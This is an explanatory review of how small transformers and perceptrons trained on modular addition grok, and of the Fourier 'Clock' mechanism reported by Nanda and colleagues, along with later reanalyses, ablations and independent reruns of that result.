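# Independent reproductions of the Fourier mechanism for grokked modular addition

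## The task, late generalisation and the Fourier basis

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number P, the modulus. On a clock face P is 12, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. Small neural networks that learn this operation are a standard test bed for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained network computes from its weights. The best-known result is from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which reported that a small transformer trained on addition mod 113 places numbers on circles and adds by rotation. Other researchers have since retrained such networks, reanalysed existing ones and tried different designs, and they disagree about part of what the networks compute.

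### A table with missing cells

The inputs run from 0 to P−1, so the whole task fits in a table of P² cells. Here is the table for P = 5 with eight cells held back:

| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 | ? |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | ? | 0 |
| **2** | ? | 3 | 4 | 0 | ? |
| **3** | 3 | ? | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | ? | ? | 2 | 3 |

The visible cells are the training pairs and the question marks are the test pairs. A network can fit the visible cells perfectly by memorising each one, but this gives it no basis for answering 1 for 2 + 4. A network that has learned the rule can also fill in the question marks. With P = 113 there are 12,769 pairs, of which Nanda and colleagues used 30% for training and the rest for testing. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't indicate that 5 comes before 6.

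Addition is symmetric, so a network can get some test pairs right because it has memorised their mirror images, such as (1, 4) for (4, 1). In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that their network, once it had memorised its training pairs, also answered their mirror images correctly and failed on all other pairs. The same effect probably explains a long plateau at 19.9% test accuracy in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, by Manir and Rupa (2026), who trained on 20% of the pairs mod 97. They described the plateau as near chance, but chance among 97 answers is about 1%. Their network adds the vectors for a and b before doing anything else, so it gives the same output for (a, b) and (b, a), and about a fifth of the test pairs have a mirror image in the training set.

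### Grokking

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, January 2022) reported that small transformers could fit the training cells of an arithmetic table early and fill in the missing ones much later. The main example was division mod 97, with half the table used for training. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 optimisation steps, but accuracy on the held-out equations took nearly a million steps to get there, with very little sign of generalisation before step 100,000. Power and colleagues called this grokking. In this run they switched off weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, to show how late generalisation can begin.

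Division mod a prime is closely related to addition, because every non-zero number is a power of one fixed number. Multiplying and dividing mod 97 therefore amount to adding and subtracting exponents mod 96. Power and colleagues also trained networks on addition, and when they plotted the output weights of one of these networks, they saw the numbers laid out in a ring, but they left open how the network used it.

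The delay depends heavily on how much of the table is used for training. For composing permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the data in training, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy tended to rise together, without grokking. Published delays also depend on how delay is defined. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, divides the time when test accuracy crosses a threshold by the time when training accuracy does, while Manir and Rupa subtract the two times and set the threshold at 99%.

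Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it outside neural networks, in linear regression and Gaussian processes. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that it occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) still treats what determines the length of the delay as a research question. Because grokking occurs in such different settings, a late jump in test accuracy is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. Someone who retrains a network on modular addition and sees the jump has reproduced grokking, but must still examine the network's internals to determine whether it uses the Fourier mechanism.

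### A one-layer transformer and a plain perceptron

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained takes three tokens as input: a, b and an equals sign. It outputs its answer at the position of the equals sign.

1. **Embedding.** A lookup table gives each token a vector of 128 numbers, and the network adds a second vector that marks the token's position. Training sets all of these values, starting from random ones.
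2. **Attention.** Four attention heads carry information from a and b to the equals sign. Each head scores the positions, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the correspondingly weighted vectors to what is already there.
3. **Neurons.** Each of 512 neurons forms a weighted sum of the result, called its pre-activation. The neuron outputs that sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. This function is the ReLU.
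4. **Logits.** Two further matrices turn the neuron outputs into 113 scores, one per candidate answer. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, averaged over pairs. Spreading probability evenly over 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7; the trained network reached 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ on its test pairs. The optimiser, AdamW, adjusts all the weights after each pass through the training set, for 40,000 passes. At the settings used, weight decay also shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step, so weights that do not help lower the loss shrink towards zero.

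Attention weights depend on a and b, and they multiply vectors that also depend on a and b. The output can therefore contain products of a quantity computed from one input and a quantity computed from the other, which matters later.

A plain multilayer perceptron has no such step. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained a version with one hidden layer and P outputs, whose input is a list of 2P zeros and ones with a single one marking a and another marking b. A hidden neuron's pre-activation is therefore a function of a plus a function of b, and the two inputs interact only when the neuron applies its non-linear function to that sum. Gromov mostly used squaring, which yields an exact product because (u + v)² contains 2uv, whereas ReLU does not. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) uses the same 2P-long input with 256 ReLU neurons and P = 97. Manir and Rupa,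 and also He et al., instead use the same set of vectors for both inputs and add the two vectors, which builds in the symmetry between a and b.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a one-layer transformer with constant attention weights is just a ReLU perceptron. Perceptrons also generalise late. Manir and Rupa measured mean delays of 50,800 steps for a transformer and 45,600 for a four-layer perceptron, over five random seeds each (a seed fixes the random starting weights). They call the two set-ups matched, though each used its own optimiser and weight decay, and the transformer delays ranged from 30,000 to 76,000 steps. So late generalisation does not depend on attention. Accuracy curves cannot show whether attention changes the algorithm.

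### Numbers on circles

For P = 12 and a whole-number frequency k, each number n sits on a circle at the angle 2πkn/P, with coordinates cos(2πkn/P) and sin(2πkn/P). With k = 1 this is the ordinary clock face, with neighbours 30 degrees apart. With k = 5, n and n + 1 are 150 degrees apart, and the order around the circle is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7. With k = 3 they are 90 degrees apart, so the numbers occupy only four points, and a number's position depends only on its remainder after division by 4. For example, 0, 4 and 8 share a point.

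Frequency 7 adds nothing to frequency 5. A step of 210 degrees forwards is a step of 150 degrees backwards, so the k = 7 circle is the k = 5 circle in a mirror. In general

cos(2π(P−k)n/P) = cos(2πkn/P) and sin(2π(P−k)n/P) = −sin(2πkn/P),

and a network can absorb the change of sign into a weight. Only frequencies up to P/2 are distinct.

A prime P removes the collisions. No k between 1 and P−1 shares a factor with P, so every frequency places the P numbers at P different points on the circle, in a different order each time. For P = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies. At k = 14 the number 8 is next to 0, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn, but at k = 35 it is almost opposite 0. Two numbers that are close together on one circle can be far apart on another, so using several frequencies can help a network distinguish them.

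These cosines and sines, together with a constant, form the discrete Fourier basis. He and colleagues write it for an odd prime P as

1/√P, √(2/P)·cos(2πkn/P), √(2/P)·sin(2πkn/P), for k = 1, …, (P−1)/2.

That makes P functions, all perpendicular to one another, so any list of P values, one for each n, can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The Fourier transform computes the weights. For a quantity that depends on both inputs, such as one neuron's output over the whole table, the basis consists of the P² products of one function of a with one function of b.

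The basis suits addition because adding c to any number turns its point through the same angle, 2πkc/P, wherever the point started. Zhao also derives an exact formula for the entire addition table. In real numbers, for odd P, it is

(1/P)·[1 + 2 Σ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/P)], with the sum over k = 1, …, (P−1)/2,

which equals 1 when c is the correct answer to a + b and 0 for every other c.

Because the Fourier basis is complete, every list of P values has a Fourier expansion, even a list of random weights. Being able to write a network's weights in cosines is therefore not evidence that it learned a Fourier structure. Stronger evidence comes from sparsity. If nearly all the size of an embedding table sits on five or six of the 56 frequencies, something in training put it there. The few frequencies that a trained network relies on are called its key frequencies.

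### Explained variance and ablation

Researchers who propose a formula for some part of a network usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE). This is one minus the ratio of the formula's sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean. A perfect formula scores 100%, and one that predicts no better than the mean scores 0%.

A high fraction of variance explained (FVE) is easier to get than it sounds. Zhong and colleagues fitted two formulas to the logits of the same network, after reducing its embedding to a single circle. One explained about 99% of the variance and the other about 75%. If they had tried only the second, 75% might have been taken as rough confirmation. The formulas have a common factor that accounts for most of the variance explained, so FVE is most informative when used to compare specific alternatives. It also counts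 all variation equally, including variation that doesn't affect which answer has the highest logit.

Ablation directly tests how much a part of the computation matters by removing or replacing it and measuring the change in loss. Zero ablation sets the part to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over inputs. To ablate in Fourier space, the experimenter applies a Fourier transform to the logits, deletes chosen frequencies, transforms back and recomputes the loss.

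Two ablations by Nanda and colleagues show why such results need interpretation. Zeroing the transformer's skip connection, which lets information bypass the neurons, raised the loss nearly fourfold, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷. Accuracy did not change, so they reasonably ignored the path from then on. Zeroing the attention heads raised the loss to 24.3, far above the 4.7 of uniform guessing. This shows that the heads matter and that the damaged network gives high confidence to wrong answers, but not what the heads compute. Zhao warns that an ablation can push a network into internal states that never occur in normal use, and that a different component might compensate on other inputs. The second problem is less serious here because an experimenter can check all P² inputs.

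### Rerun, re-analysis, extension

A rerun trains new networks by the published procedure to test whether the result depended on a lucky seed or on some detail that the paper omitted. A re-analysis re-examines existing networks, which can show that a description of them is wrong but not how common such networks are. An extension changes the setting, for instance the modulus, the architecture or the operation. A successful extension broadens the claim, but a failed one does not refute the original, because a perceptron that works differently does not contradict a claim about transformers.

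How much a reproduction adds depends on what it shares with the original. Nanda and colleagues published a notebook with their code and trained checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). Running that notebook with a new seed mostly tests whether the result depends on the seed. Rewriting the training code from the paper also tests the training recipe, and rewriting the analysis tests the choices made in picking key frequencies and fitting formulas. New authors help too, mainly because they have less invested in the original description. Using a different architecture departs furthest from the original code, but it tests a somewhat different claim.

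A single run is weak evidence either way, because small changes in setup can affect whether and when a network groks. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026) reports that for transformers of about 10,000 parameters, changing only the floating-point environment (how the machine rounds its arithmetic) changes whether the network groks for 16–19% of seeds, though the overall rate stays statistically the same. Manir and Rupa found similar variation when they changed only the seed. Of five otherwise identical two-layer perceptrons, three generalised after delays of 20,000 to 32,000 steps, one took 210,000, and one had not generalised when training stopped at 400,000.

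### Two claims

The 2023 result contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the network represents each number n by cos(2πkn/P) and sin(2πkn/P) at a few key frequencies. A Fourier transform of the embedding table, or of a perceptron's input weights, tests this claim almost directly.

The second concerns how the network combines the two inputs. Write θ for the angle of a on one circle and φ for the angle of b. Nanda and colleagues proposed that the network multiplies coordinates, using

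cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ

and the matching identity for the sine. They called this Fourier multiplication, and Zhong and colleagues renamed it the Clock. Zhong and colleagues also described an alternative, the Pizza, which starts from the same circles and adds the two points as vectors. The sum lies along the line at angle (θ + φ)/2, so its direction still determines the answer, but its length shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. The Clock needs multiplication. The Pizza needs only an absolute value, which ReLU neurons supply easily.

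Finding circles in an embedding therefore supports the first claim but leaves the second open. Finding cosines of a + b − c in the logits also leaves it open, because any logits that depend only on a + b − c can be expanded into cosines and sines of that kind, however the network computes them. Evidence for the second claim has to come from the network's intermediate steps, or from where the logits depart from that ideal form, such as by depending on a − b.

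## The original analysis of a transformer trained on addition mod 113

Both claims rest on a detailed study of one trained network. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), an online write-up with a notebook of code, first described the network's algorithm. The 2023 paper by Nanda and colleagues covers the same network, adds checks and repeats part of the analysis on other networks. Nanda worked out the algorithm from the finished weights, and had not predicted it or steered training towards it.

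### The recipe

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Task | a + b mod 113 |
| Training set | 30% of the 12,769 pairs, about 3,830 |
| Architecture | one-layer transformer, width 128 |
| Attention | 4 heads of 32 dimensions each |
| Neurons | 512, with ReLU |
| Optimiser | AdamW, learning rate 0.001, weight decay 1 |
| Length | 40,000 epochs |

The design omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers apply between layers, so there are fewer non-linear operations to explain. The network fits its training pairs within about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training set) and starts to produce correct outputs for unseen pairs at around 10,000.

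The run continued to 50,000 epochs. Nanda and Lieberum saw a small further change near epoch 43,000, when the network began to attend to the equals sign. They could not explain it and did not think it central, so they analysed the weights from before that point. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, loaded the public checkpoint from epoch 40,000 and confirmed that it answers all 12,769 pairs correctly, with a mean loss of 2.41 × 10⁻⁷.

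### The proposed algorithm

For one key frequency k, the angles of a, b and a candidate answer c are θ = 2πka/113, φ = 2πkb/113 and ψ = 2πkc/113, respectively. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network proceeds as follows.

1. **Look up.** The embedding supplies cos θ and sin θ for a, and cos φ and sin φ for b.
2. **Multiply.** The attention and neuron layers form the products cos θ cos φ, sin θ sin φ, sin θ cos φ and cos θ sin φ.
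3. **Combine.** Adding and subtracting the products gives the coordinates of the sum:
   cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ
   sin(θ + φ) = sin θ cos φ + cos θ sin φ
4. **Score.** Each candidate c receives
   cos(θ + φ − ψ) = cos(θ + φ) cos ψ + sin(θ + φ) sin ψ.
5. **Add up.** The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the key frequencies.

The identities in step 3 are complex multiplication written out in coordinates. If the point for a is the complex number cos θ + i sin θ and the point for b is cos φ + i sin φ, their product lies on the same circle at angle θ + φ. Equating real parts gives the first identity, and equating imaginary parts gives the second. Taking the remainder mod 113 requires no separate step, because adding 113 to a number turns its point through k full circles, back to where it started.

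Step 1 is easy for a network, since a lookup table can store any function of a single input. Steps 3 to 5 are also easy, because cos ψ and sin ψ are constants for a fixed candidate c, so all three steps are weighted sums that one matrix can compute together. Only step 2 requires a non-linear operation, and most of the later disagreement is about how the network performs it.

No cosine exceeds 1, so the total in step 5 is largest when every cosine equals 1. Because 113 is prime, that happens only when c is the correct answer.

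### A worked sum: 50 + 71

In addition mod 113, 50 + 71 is 8, the remainder when 121 is divided by 113. The network's key frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

At frequency 14, the number 50 lies 14 × 50 = 700 steps around the circle, where one step is 1/113 of a turn. That is six full turns and 22 steps. The number 71 lies at 994 steps, or eight full turns and 90 steps. Together they make 112 steps, which is also the position of 8, since 14 × 8 = 112. In coordinates, cos θ = 0.341, sin θ = 0.940, cos φ = 0.288 and sin φ = −0.958, so

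cos(θ + φ) = 0.341 × 0.288 + 0.940 × 0.958 = 0.098 + 0.900 = 0.998.

The second identity gives −0.056 for the sine. These are the coordinates of the point for 8.

Step 4 compares this point with each candidate. The table shows the cosines for the right answer and two wrong ones, with equal weight on every frequency.

| Frequency | c = 8 (right) | c = 0 | c = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
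| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| **Total** | **5** | **1.40** | **2.59** |

With frequency 14 alone, the answer 0 would score less than 0.002 below the right answer, 8, but frequency 35 separates the two. Over all five frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 24 and 105, which are each 16 places from the right answer and score about 2.4 below it. Nanda and colleagues use the same offsets, 8 and 16, to explain why the network needs several frequencies. They give −0.56 for frequency 52 at offset 16, apparently with two digits swapped. The correct value is −0.65, which makes their point slightly stronger.

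The trained network weights frequencies 42 and 52 roughly 1.5 times as heavily as each of its other three frequencies.

### Evidence from weights and activations

The embedding table has non-negligible components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies. Five are the key frequencies. The sixth is 31, which the neurons barely use, and Nanda and Lieberum did not know why the network embeds it. The same frequencies appear again later in the network. For example, the attention of one head varies with frequency 35, and the first neuron's output varies with frequency 42. When the logits are Fourier transformed over both inputs, only 20 of the 12,769 components are sizeable. These are the four products of sines and cosines at each of the five key frequencies.

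This sparsity supports the first claim but not the second, and Nanda and colleagues themselves call it suggestive.

Their second line of evidence concerns the matrix that converts 512 neuron outputs into 113 logits. After a Fourier transform over the 113 answers, nearly all of the matrix lies in ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The remainder has under 0.55% of the matrix's norm (the square root of its summed squared entries). In a random matrix, ten of the 113 directions would hold about 9% of the squared norm. *Neel’s Modular Arithmetic Model*, a researcher's online notes on the paper, points out that the key frequencies are also easiest to identify in this matrix, so some fit at those frequencies is guaranteed, though not one that leaves such a small remainder.

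Each of the ten directions corresponds to a particular weighted sum of neuron outputs. Nanda and colleagues computed each sum for every pair of inputs and expanded the result in sines and cosines. For the cosine direction at frequency 14 the two largest terms were

44.6 cos θ cos φ − 43.6 sin θ sin φ ≈ 44.1 cos(θ + φ).

The near-equality of the two coefficients matters because A cos θ cos φ − B sin θ sin φ equals ½(A + B) cos(θ + φ) + ½(A − B) cos(θ − φ), so any difference between A and B adds a term that depends on a − b and doesn't help with addition. Here that term has a coefficient of only 0.5. A single cosine or sine of a + b explains 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance in each of the ten directions. Five cosines of a + b − c, with one fitted weight each, explain 95% of the variance in the logits.

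The third line of evidence comes from individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, a formula at a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's output. The formula has nine terms: a constant, the sine and cosine of each input, and the four products of one input's sine or cosine with the other's. The neurons' effects on the logits also group by frequency. For instance, the 44 neurons at frequency 14 affect the logits almost entirely through sines and cosines of that frequency. Nanda and Lieberum found another group of neurons that are tied to no particular frequency and are positive on every input, so the ReLU has no effect on them. The purpose of this group remained unclear.

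One neuron written out in full shows how far a single unit is from computing a clean sum. Nanda and Lieberum give the output of the first neuron, at frequency 42, as approximately

109 − 39(cos θ + cos φ) − 76(sin θ + sin φ) + 36(cos θ sin φ + sin θ cos φ) − 10 cos θ cos φ + 38 sin θ sin φ.

By the identities above, the last three terms equal 36 sin(θ + φ) − 24 cos(θ + φ) + 14 cos(θ − φ). So the neuron carries information about the sum, but its waves in a alone and in b alone are each about twice as large as its wave in the sum, and it also includes a wave in the difference. The clean cosine of θ + φ appears only after the output matrix adds up many neurons and the unwanted terms largely cancel.

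### Evidence from ablation

For their fourth line of evidence, Nanda and colleagues used ablations to test whether the network depends on the terms that the algorithm uses.

| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons by their fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten output directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
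| Keep only cosines and sines of the sum in the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits by five fitted cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten output directions | 5.27 |

Removing any single key frequency also raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did not raise it at all. The paper measures progress during training with restricted and excluded loss, which apply the same kind of ablation to earlier checkpoints.

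Discarding most of the network's output improves it because the discarded terms act as noise on unseen pairs. The network already answers every pair correctly, so the improvement is only in confidence, and it lowers a loss that was already tiny. Nanda and Lieberum attribute some of the noise to leftover memorisation, because the finished network still does slightly better on its training pairs than on the rest.

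The last row of the table shows that without the ten directions, the network has a higher loss than the 4.7 of uniform guessing. The network therefore needs the cosines and sines of the sum and almost nothing else. However, these ablations all act on the neurons' outputs or on later quantities, so they cannot show how the neurons come to represent the sum.

### The attention heads: two multiply, two amplify

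Attention can form products of the two inputs, so it is the obvious place to look for the multiplication. Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network's four heads do.

The heads pay almost no attention to the equals sign (0.1% to 0.4% on average), so each head in effect divides its attention between a and b. The division depends on the difference between two scores, one looked up for a and one for b. In every head the table of scores is close to a single wave. The softmax would normally distort the difference, but over the range that occurs here it is nearly a straight line, and replacing it by an actual straight line lowered the test loss slightly, to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷. The share of attention that goes to a is therefore approximately

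½ + α(cos θ − cos φ) + β(sin θ − sin φ),

with an FVE between 97.9% and 99.1% for each head. The frequency is 35 for head 0, 52 for head 2, and 42 for both head 1 and head 3.

A head's output is its share for a times the vector read from a, plus the remaining share times the vector read from b. Suppose that β is zero and that one coordinate of those vectors is the sine of the angle. The part of the output that depends on the varying share is then

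α(cos θ − cos φ)(sin θ − sin φ) = −α sin(θ + φ) + ½α(sin 2θ + sin 2φ).

The first term on the right is the sine of the sum, up to a constant. The remaining terms are waves in one input at twice the frequency. Heads 0 and 2 approximately fit this description, since the vectors they read are concentrated at the same frequency as their attention.

Heads 1 and 3 instead amplify the existing waves. They read nearly identical vectors, containing all five key frequencies, and their coefficients are almost exactly opposite (α is 0.27 in one and −0.26 in the other). When one head shifts its attention towards a, the other shifts towards b by the same amount. When their outputs are added, the products cancel, leaving the vector for a plus the vector for b. Nanda and colleagues suggest that weight decay keeps the embedding small, so the network uses two heads to amplify it.

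If this account is right, attention supplies products at only two of the five key frequencies, 35 and 52, and the ReLU neurons must supply them at the other three, 14, 41 and 42. The first neuron, written out above, is at frequency 42.

### The authors' own reruns

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks the same way but with different random seeds. Each learned a different set of key frequencies: 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one; 40, 44 and 53 in another; 31, 45, 49 and 52 in a third; and 17, 32, 42 and 51 in the last. The particular frequencies therefore seem to depend on the random seed. The rest of the pattern held. A single cosine or sine of the sum explained 92.7% to 99.3% of the variance in every output direction. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

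The original analysis also covered 27 other networks that generalised, trained with different set-ups. Some used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, instead of weight decay. In the table below, the neuron FVE is the share of variance explained by one cosine or sine of the sum, averaged over a network's output directions.

| Set-up | Networks | Key frequencies in each | Logit FVE | Neuron FVE |
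|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–90% of pairs in training | 6 | 2–5 | 63.9–99.0% | 83.3–98.9% |
| Two layers | 5 | 3–5 | 84.0–91.8% | 71.9–95.2% |
| P = 53 | 5 | 3–4 | 88.5–98.2% | 90.2–98.3% |
| P = 109 | 5 | 4–5 | 95.2–98.5% | 94.7–98.1% |
| Dropout 0.5 | 3 | 5–7 | 86.1–89.4% | 85.6–88.9% |
| Dropout 0.2 | 3 | 8–9 | 71.3–74.2% | 65.0–71.4% |

The networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised immediately, without grokking. The formula still fit most of them well, with a logit FVE of 96.4% at 60% of the data, 99.0% at 70% and 98.6% at 90%. So the Fourier structure does not depend on a delay between memorising and generalising.

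The weakest fit in the table is 63.9%, for the network trained on 80% of the pairs. This network gets more than 99.95% of test pairs right, and with its two listed frequencies, 38 and 41, the formula fits the neurons quite well (94.1%). The most likely explanation is that the analysis missed a frequency. If the network used only 38 and 41, with equal weights, an answer three places off would get a total of 1.85, compared with 2 for the right answer. That margin is very small for a network with a test loss of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷. Nanda and colleagues do not discuss this case.

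The averages also hide some weak fits. For the networks trained on 40% and 50% of the data, the neuron FVE averages 83% and 85%, but its standard deviation is 26 and 28 percentage points, so at least one direction in each network must fit badly.

The networks with dropout 0.2 fit the original description less well. Their logit FVE is only 71–74%, and the embedding is not sparse in the Fourier basis in any of the six dropout networks, which weakens the first claim as well as the second. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these networks needed longer training, and that dropout forces a network to spread its computation more widely. Both explanations are plausible, and the dropout 0.2 networks were slightly less accurate, at about 99.6%. But an FVE of 71–74% is too low to establish a specific formula, since Zhong and colleagues got 75% from the worse of the two formulas they compared.

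With P = 53, no networks generalised at weight decay 1, but raising weight decay to 5 fixed this. With P = 401, networks trained on 20% or 30% of the pairs generalised immediately, and those trained on 5% or 10% never did, so Nanda and colleagues could not produce grokking with that modulus.

They conclude from these runs that every network they trained with weight decay uses some variation of Fourier multiplication if it generalised. The runs support the claims about representation and output much better than the claim about multiplication, because both FVE columns measure whether cosines and sines of the sum are present after the neurons' computation. The paper's breakdown of attention heads into multipliers and amplifiers covers only the original network.

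### How the neurons form the products

Nanda and colleagues showed directly that, in the original network, the embedding holds waves at a few frequencies, the neurons' outputs contain products of those waves, and the logits depend on the combinations of those products that give a + b. They also traced how two attention heads approximately compute some of the products. Their account of how the neurons produce the rest is largely inferred from the neurons' inputs and outputs.

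Nanda and Lieberum had part of an answer. A ReLU bends its input at zero, and the bend creates product terms. They give the approximation

ReLU(0.5 + cos θ + cos φ) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695(cos θ + cos φ) + 0.43 cos θ cos φ.

A neuron that only adds two waves can therefore produce an output containing their product. Nanda was surprised that the network used ReLUs this way when attention was available. But the approximation covers one convenient neuron and does not explain how hundreds of neurons with different weights combine so that the sum remains and the other terms cancel. The write-up calls the details of the multiplication "highly convoluted". Although the 2023 abstract describes the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, Nanda later wrote that some details of this network were still not fully understood.

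Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) noticed the same gap. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, they write that the 2023 analysis found sparse descriptions of the neuron layer's inputs and outputs, but not of how the layer turns one into the other. In their view, checking the layer's output on every possible input does not explain the layer, since the same check would work for a layer that nobody understood. *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model* contains a similar doubt about whether the network uses the trigonometric identities. Its author also could not find the code behind the 2023 paper's plot of how well single frequencies fit the neurons.

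Fuentes and colleagues tested the multiplication differently, by varying the inputs continuously instead of using only the 113 numbers. They fed the network one key frequency at a time and measured how the neurons' contribution to the logits changed when the first input moved slightly. Multiplying by a fixed complex number only rotates and rescales, so it turns a tiny circle into another tiny circle. The trained network turned tiny circles into ellipses, whose long axis was typically 1.9 to 2.6 times the short one, depending on the frequency. It also reversed orientation, as a mirror does, on 1.3% of the grid at frequency 14 and 21.5% at frequency 42.

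On their scale of distortion, exact multiplication scores 0 and a random bilinear map has a median of 1. The median over the five frequencies fell from 0.94 before training to 0.39 after, so training brought the network closer to multiplication without reaching it. The network can still be perfectly accurate because it never has to handle a point between two numbers. At a checkpoint from around the start of generalisation, the distortion for a given pair of inputs was almost unrelated to how clearly the network's output favoured the right answer. The Clock's formula therefore describes the network's results at the 113 numbers better than it describes the function the layers compute.

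## Reruns of the original recipe by other people

People learning interpretability often repeat the 2023 result as an exercise, and Nanda has made this easy. The notebook and checkpoints are public, and *Paper Replication Walkthrough* shows him and Jess Smith, a co-author of the 2023 paper, coding a replication in a three-part video. Reruns by other people differ mainly in how much of this material they reuse.

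### A notebook that reloads the original network

In April 2024 Dani Balcells and Régis Schiavi worked through the result after taking ARENA, a course that teaches interpretability through coding exercises. *Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024) calls the project a replication, but they trained no network. They loaded saved weights from a complete training run, using the file *grokking_full_run_data*, uploaded by callummcdougall. This is almost certainly the original run, because the five key frequencies are the same and the groups of neurons tuned to them contain, in order of frequency, 44, 93, 145, 87 and 64 neurons, for a total of 433, as in the original.

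Balcells and Schiavi repeated the Fourier spectra, the neuron fits, the excluded loss and several ablations:

| Change to the network | Loss over all pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 2.02 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only key-frequency terms in the 433 tuned neurons | 1.87 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The same, and remove the other 79 neurons | 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Remove the neurons at frequency 14 | 0.0002 |
| Remove the neurons at frequency 52 | 0.024 |
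| Keep only cosines and sines of the sum in the logits | 1.05 × 10⁻⁹ |

Removing the 79 untuned neurons, whose purpose Nanda and Lieberum could not explain, raises the loss sixfold, so they help slightly. Balcells also writes that removing any one frequency is not catastrophic for the network, whereas Nanda and colleagues reported a significant increase in loss. Both descriptions are fair, because a loss of 0.024 is about 100,000 times the starting value but still equivalent to giving every right answer a probability of about 98%.

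The notebook adds little as a test of the interpretation. Balcells says that it borrows heavily from ARENA and that Nanda wrote most of the code for the section on training. Rerunning shared course code can confirm that the published files still produce the published numbers, but it is unlikely to expose a mistake in the original analysis. Balcells also did not fully understand the course's argument for how ReLU neurons produce products of waves, which is the most important step for the second claim, and accepted it as a "small leap of faith".

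### Newly trained transformers

Other people have trained new networks. Hugging Face, a site for sharing trained models, hosts 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, with runs at moduli 53 and 113, and *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer*, with one run at 113. feifan, in *Deconstructing Grokking*, trained 29 networks at 113. Fuentes and colleagues trained six to see whether their distortion measurements would recur. All of these networks used the 2023 architecture.

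Two other studies changed more of the original recipe. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, used modulus 29 and a transformer with half the width and half the neurons. Manir and Rupa examined the embedding of one transformer at modulus 97.

| Source | Modulus | New networks | Code or recipe | Evidence repeated | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balcells | 113 | none | ARENA course code | spectra, neuron fits, ablations | training |
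| 575-lab | 53, 113 | 1 and 2 | own code | embedding spectrum | neuron fits, ablations |
| *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer* | 113 | 1 | TransformerLens library | embedding spectrum, neuron fits, restricted and excluded loss | how neurons form products |
| feifan | 113 | 29 | own code | spectra, ablations | neuron fits |
| Fuentes and colleagues | 113 | 6 | published settings | embedding spectrum, distortion | ablations |
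| Lin | 29 | several | published design, scaled down | Fourier directions in several layers | ablations |
| Manir and Rupa | 97 | 1 | own design | embedding spectrum | neuron fits, ablations |

The 575-lab runs are a good test of the training recipe because 575-lab probably wrote its own training code. Its checkpoints use a JAX format, whereas Nanda and colleagues used PyTorch. The network at modulus 113 passed 90% test accuracy at epoch 10,017, close to the original.

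These networks support the first claim well. In 575-lab's embeddings, four frequencies account for 92% of the variance at modulus 113 and 96% at modulus 53. The network in *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer* uses frequencies 9, 33, 36, 38 and 55, and a single frequency explains about 85% of its neurons well, the same share as in the original. Lin's main network uses only two frequencies, 1 and 12. Manir and Rupa found 98.5% of the embedding's energy in five frequencies, but one of the five is frequency 0, a constant, so their network has four waves. The six networks of Fuentes and colleagues are weaker evidence of sparsity, because the researchers always selected the five strongest frequencies in each network.

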